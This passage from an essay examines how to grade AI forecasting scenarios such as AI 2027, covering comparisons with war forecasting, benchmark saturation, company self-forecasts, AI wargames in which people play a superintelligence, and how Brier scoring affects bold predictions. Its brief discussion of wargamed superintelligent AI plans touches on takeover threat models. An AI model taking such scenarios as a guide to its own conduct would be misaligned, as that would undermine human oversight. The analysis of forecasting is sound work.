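Rival forecasts also show which claims deserve the most attention, namely those to which the forecasters assign very different probabilities. When an *AI 2027* author replied to the sceptic's predictions, the two agreed on most of them, because the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecast. Grading those shared predictions will not settle their dispute. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios to encourage such comparisons, but Lifland was disappointed by how few exciting ones arrived.

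### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting a third world war in 2027, though they thought AI was an even larger departure from past cases. They also compared it to the American military's war games about Taiwan. These comparisons can show how people misjudge rivals and dates and overlook possibilities, but AI differs from war in ways that affect how AI scenarios should be scored.

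The most helpful difference is that AI forecasts can be checked sooner. An officer who in 1995 forecast the weapons of 2020 might have retired before anyone could check, while an AI forecaster can learn something within a few months. Outsiders can also test the models that companies release to the public, which they could not do with Soviet missiles. However, a lot of the evidence is still secret, including the size of the largest training runs and much of what METR saw at Anthropic.

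The public measures also become less useful as models improve. A test that every model passes can no longer show progress, whereas a missile's range in kilometres means the same thing however good missiles become. FrontierMath, for example, was nearly saturated within two years. Apart from the length of coding tasks, the benchmarks that the AI Futures Project now considers most important did not exist when it wrote *AI 2027*, so it made no predictions about them. Redwood Research warned that even METR's coding tasks might be too easy to be meaningful by the end of 2026. Scenario writers can reduce the problem by including measures with no ceiling, such as revenue or the cost of doing a fixed job, though these are less direct measures of what they want to know.

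Scenarios can also change the companies they describe. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played the AI Futures Project's exercise, much as American officers played out a Pacific war at the Naval War College and later planned the real one. A company's forecast about itself is even harder to interpret. OpenAI has published a goal of automating AI research by March 2028 and says it plans around that date. Meeting the goal would partly show that somebody carried out a plan, as with the start of the bombing of North Vietnam. A grader can allow for this by separating what a company can decide, such as how much to spend, from what it can only attempt, such as making a model that does research well. A company can also decide to slow down, so a scenario that frightens its readers might prevent the events it describes.

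Wargames about AI have a weakness that ordinary wargames do not, because no person can play a superintelligence properly. A retired Marine, by contrast, can think of most things an enemy general might do. Adler admitted that the AI's plans in the exercise were probably worse than anything a real one would invent. Such games can show how people might react to a very capable AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do.

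### Does scoring make authors timid?

An author who expects a public grade may leave out everything surprising. Lifland said one drawback of putting more drastic events into *AI 2027* would have been that it "gives more ammo for critics". The main reason to write scenarios is to make people consider what they would otherwise ignore, so grading would defeat that purpose if it produced only predictable ones.

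Hit rates discourage authors from predicting drastic events, because they penalise every unlikely claim that fails. The Brier score does this much less, because an author who honestly gives a drastic event a low probability loses very little if it doesn't happen. Suppose a baseline gives an event a 2 per cent chance and a bolder author gives it 20. If the event happens, the author's squared error is 0.64 and the baseline's is 0.96, so the author does better by 0.32. If it doesn't happen, the author does worse by only 0.04. One success therefore offsets about eight failures, and the bolder forecast scores better overall if such events happen more than about one time in nine. Counting missed developments also penalises authors for leaving out drastic events that then happen.

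The score rightly penalises an author who writes "will" about an event that should have been given a 20 per cent chance. A story needs definite events, but each added detail makes the whole less probable, so the probabilities belong in a table beside the story. The author can then have China seize a data centre in chapter three and give that event a 5 per cent chance in the table.

Some authors will stay timid whatever the scoring rule, because they know a newspaper is more likely to report that a famous scenario was wrong about the data centre than to print a table of Brier scores. Funders could help by judging authors on their whole record over several scenarios, including their results on events that almost nobody else listed.
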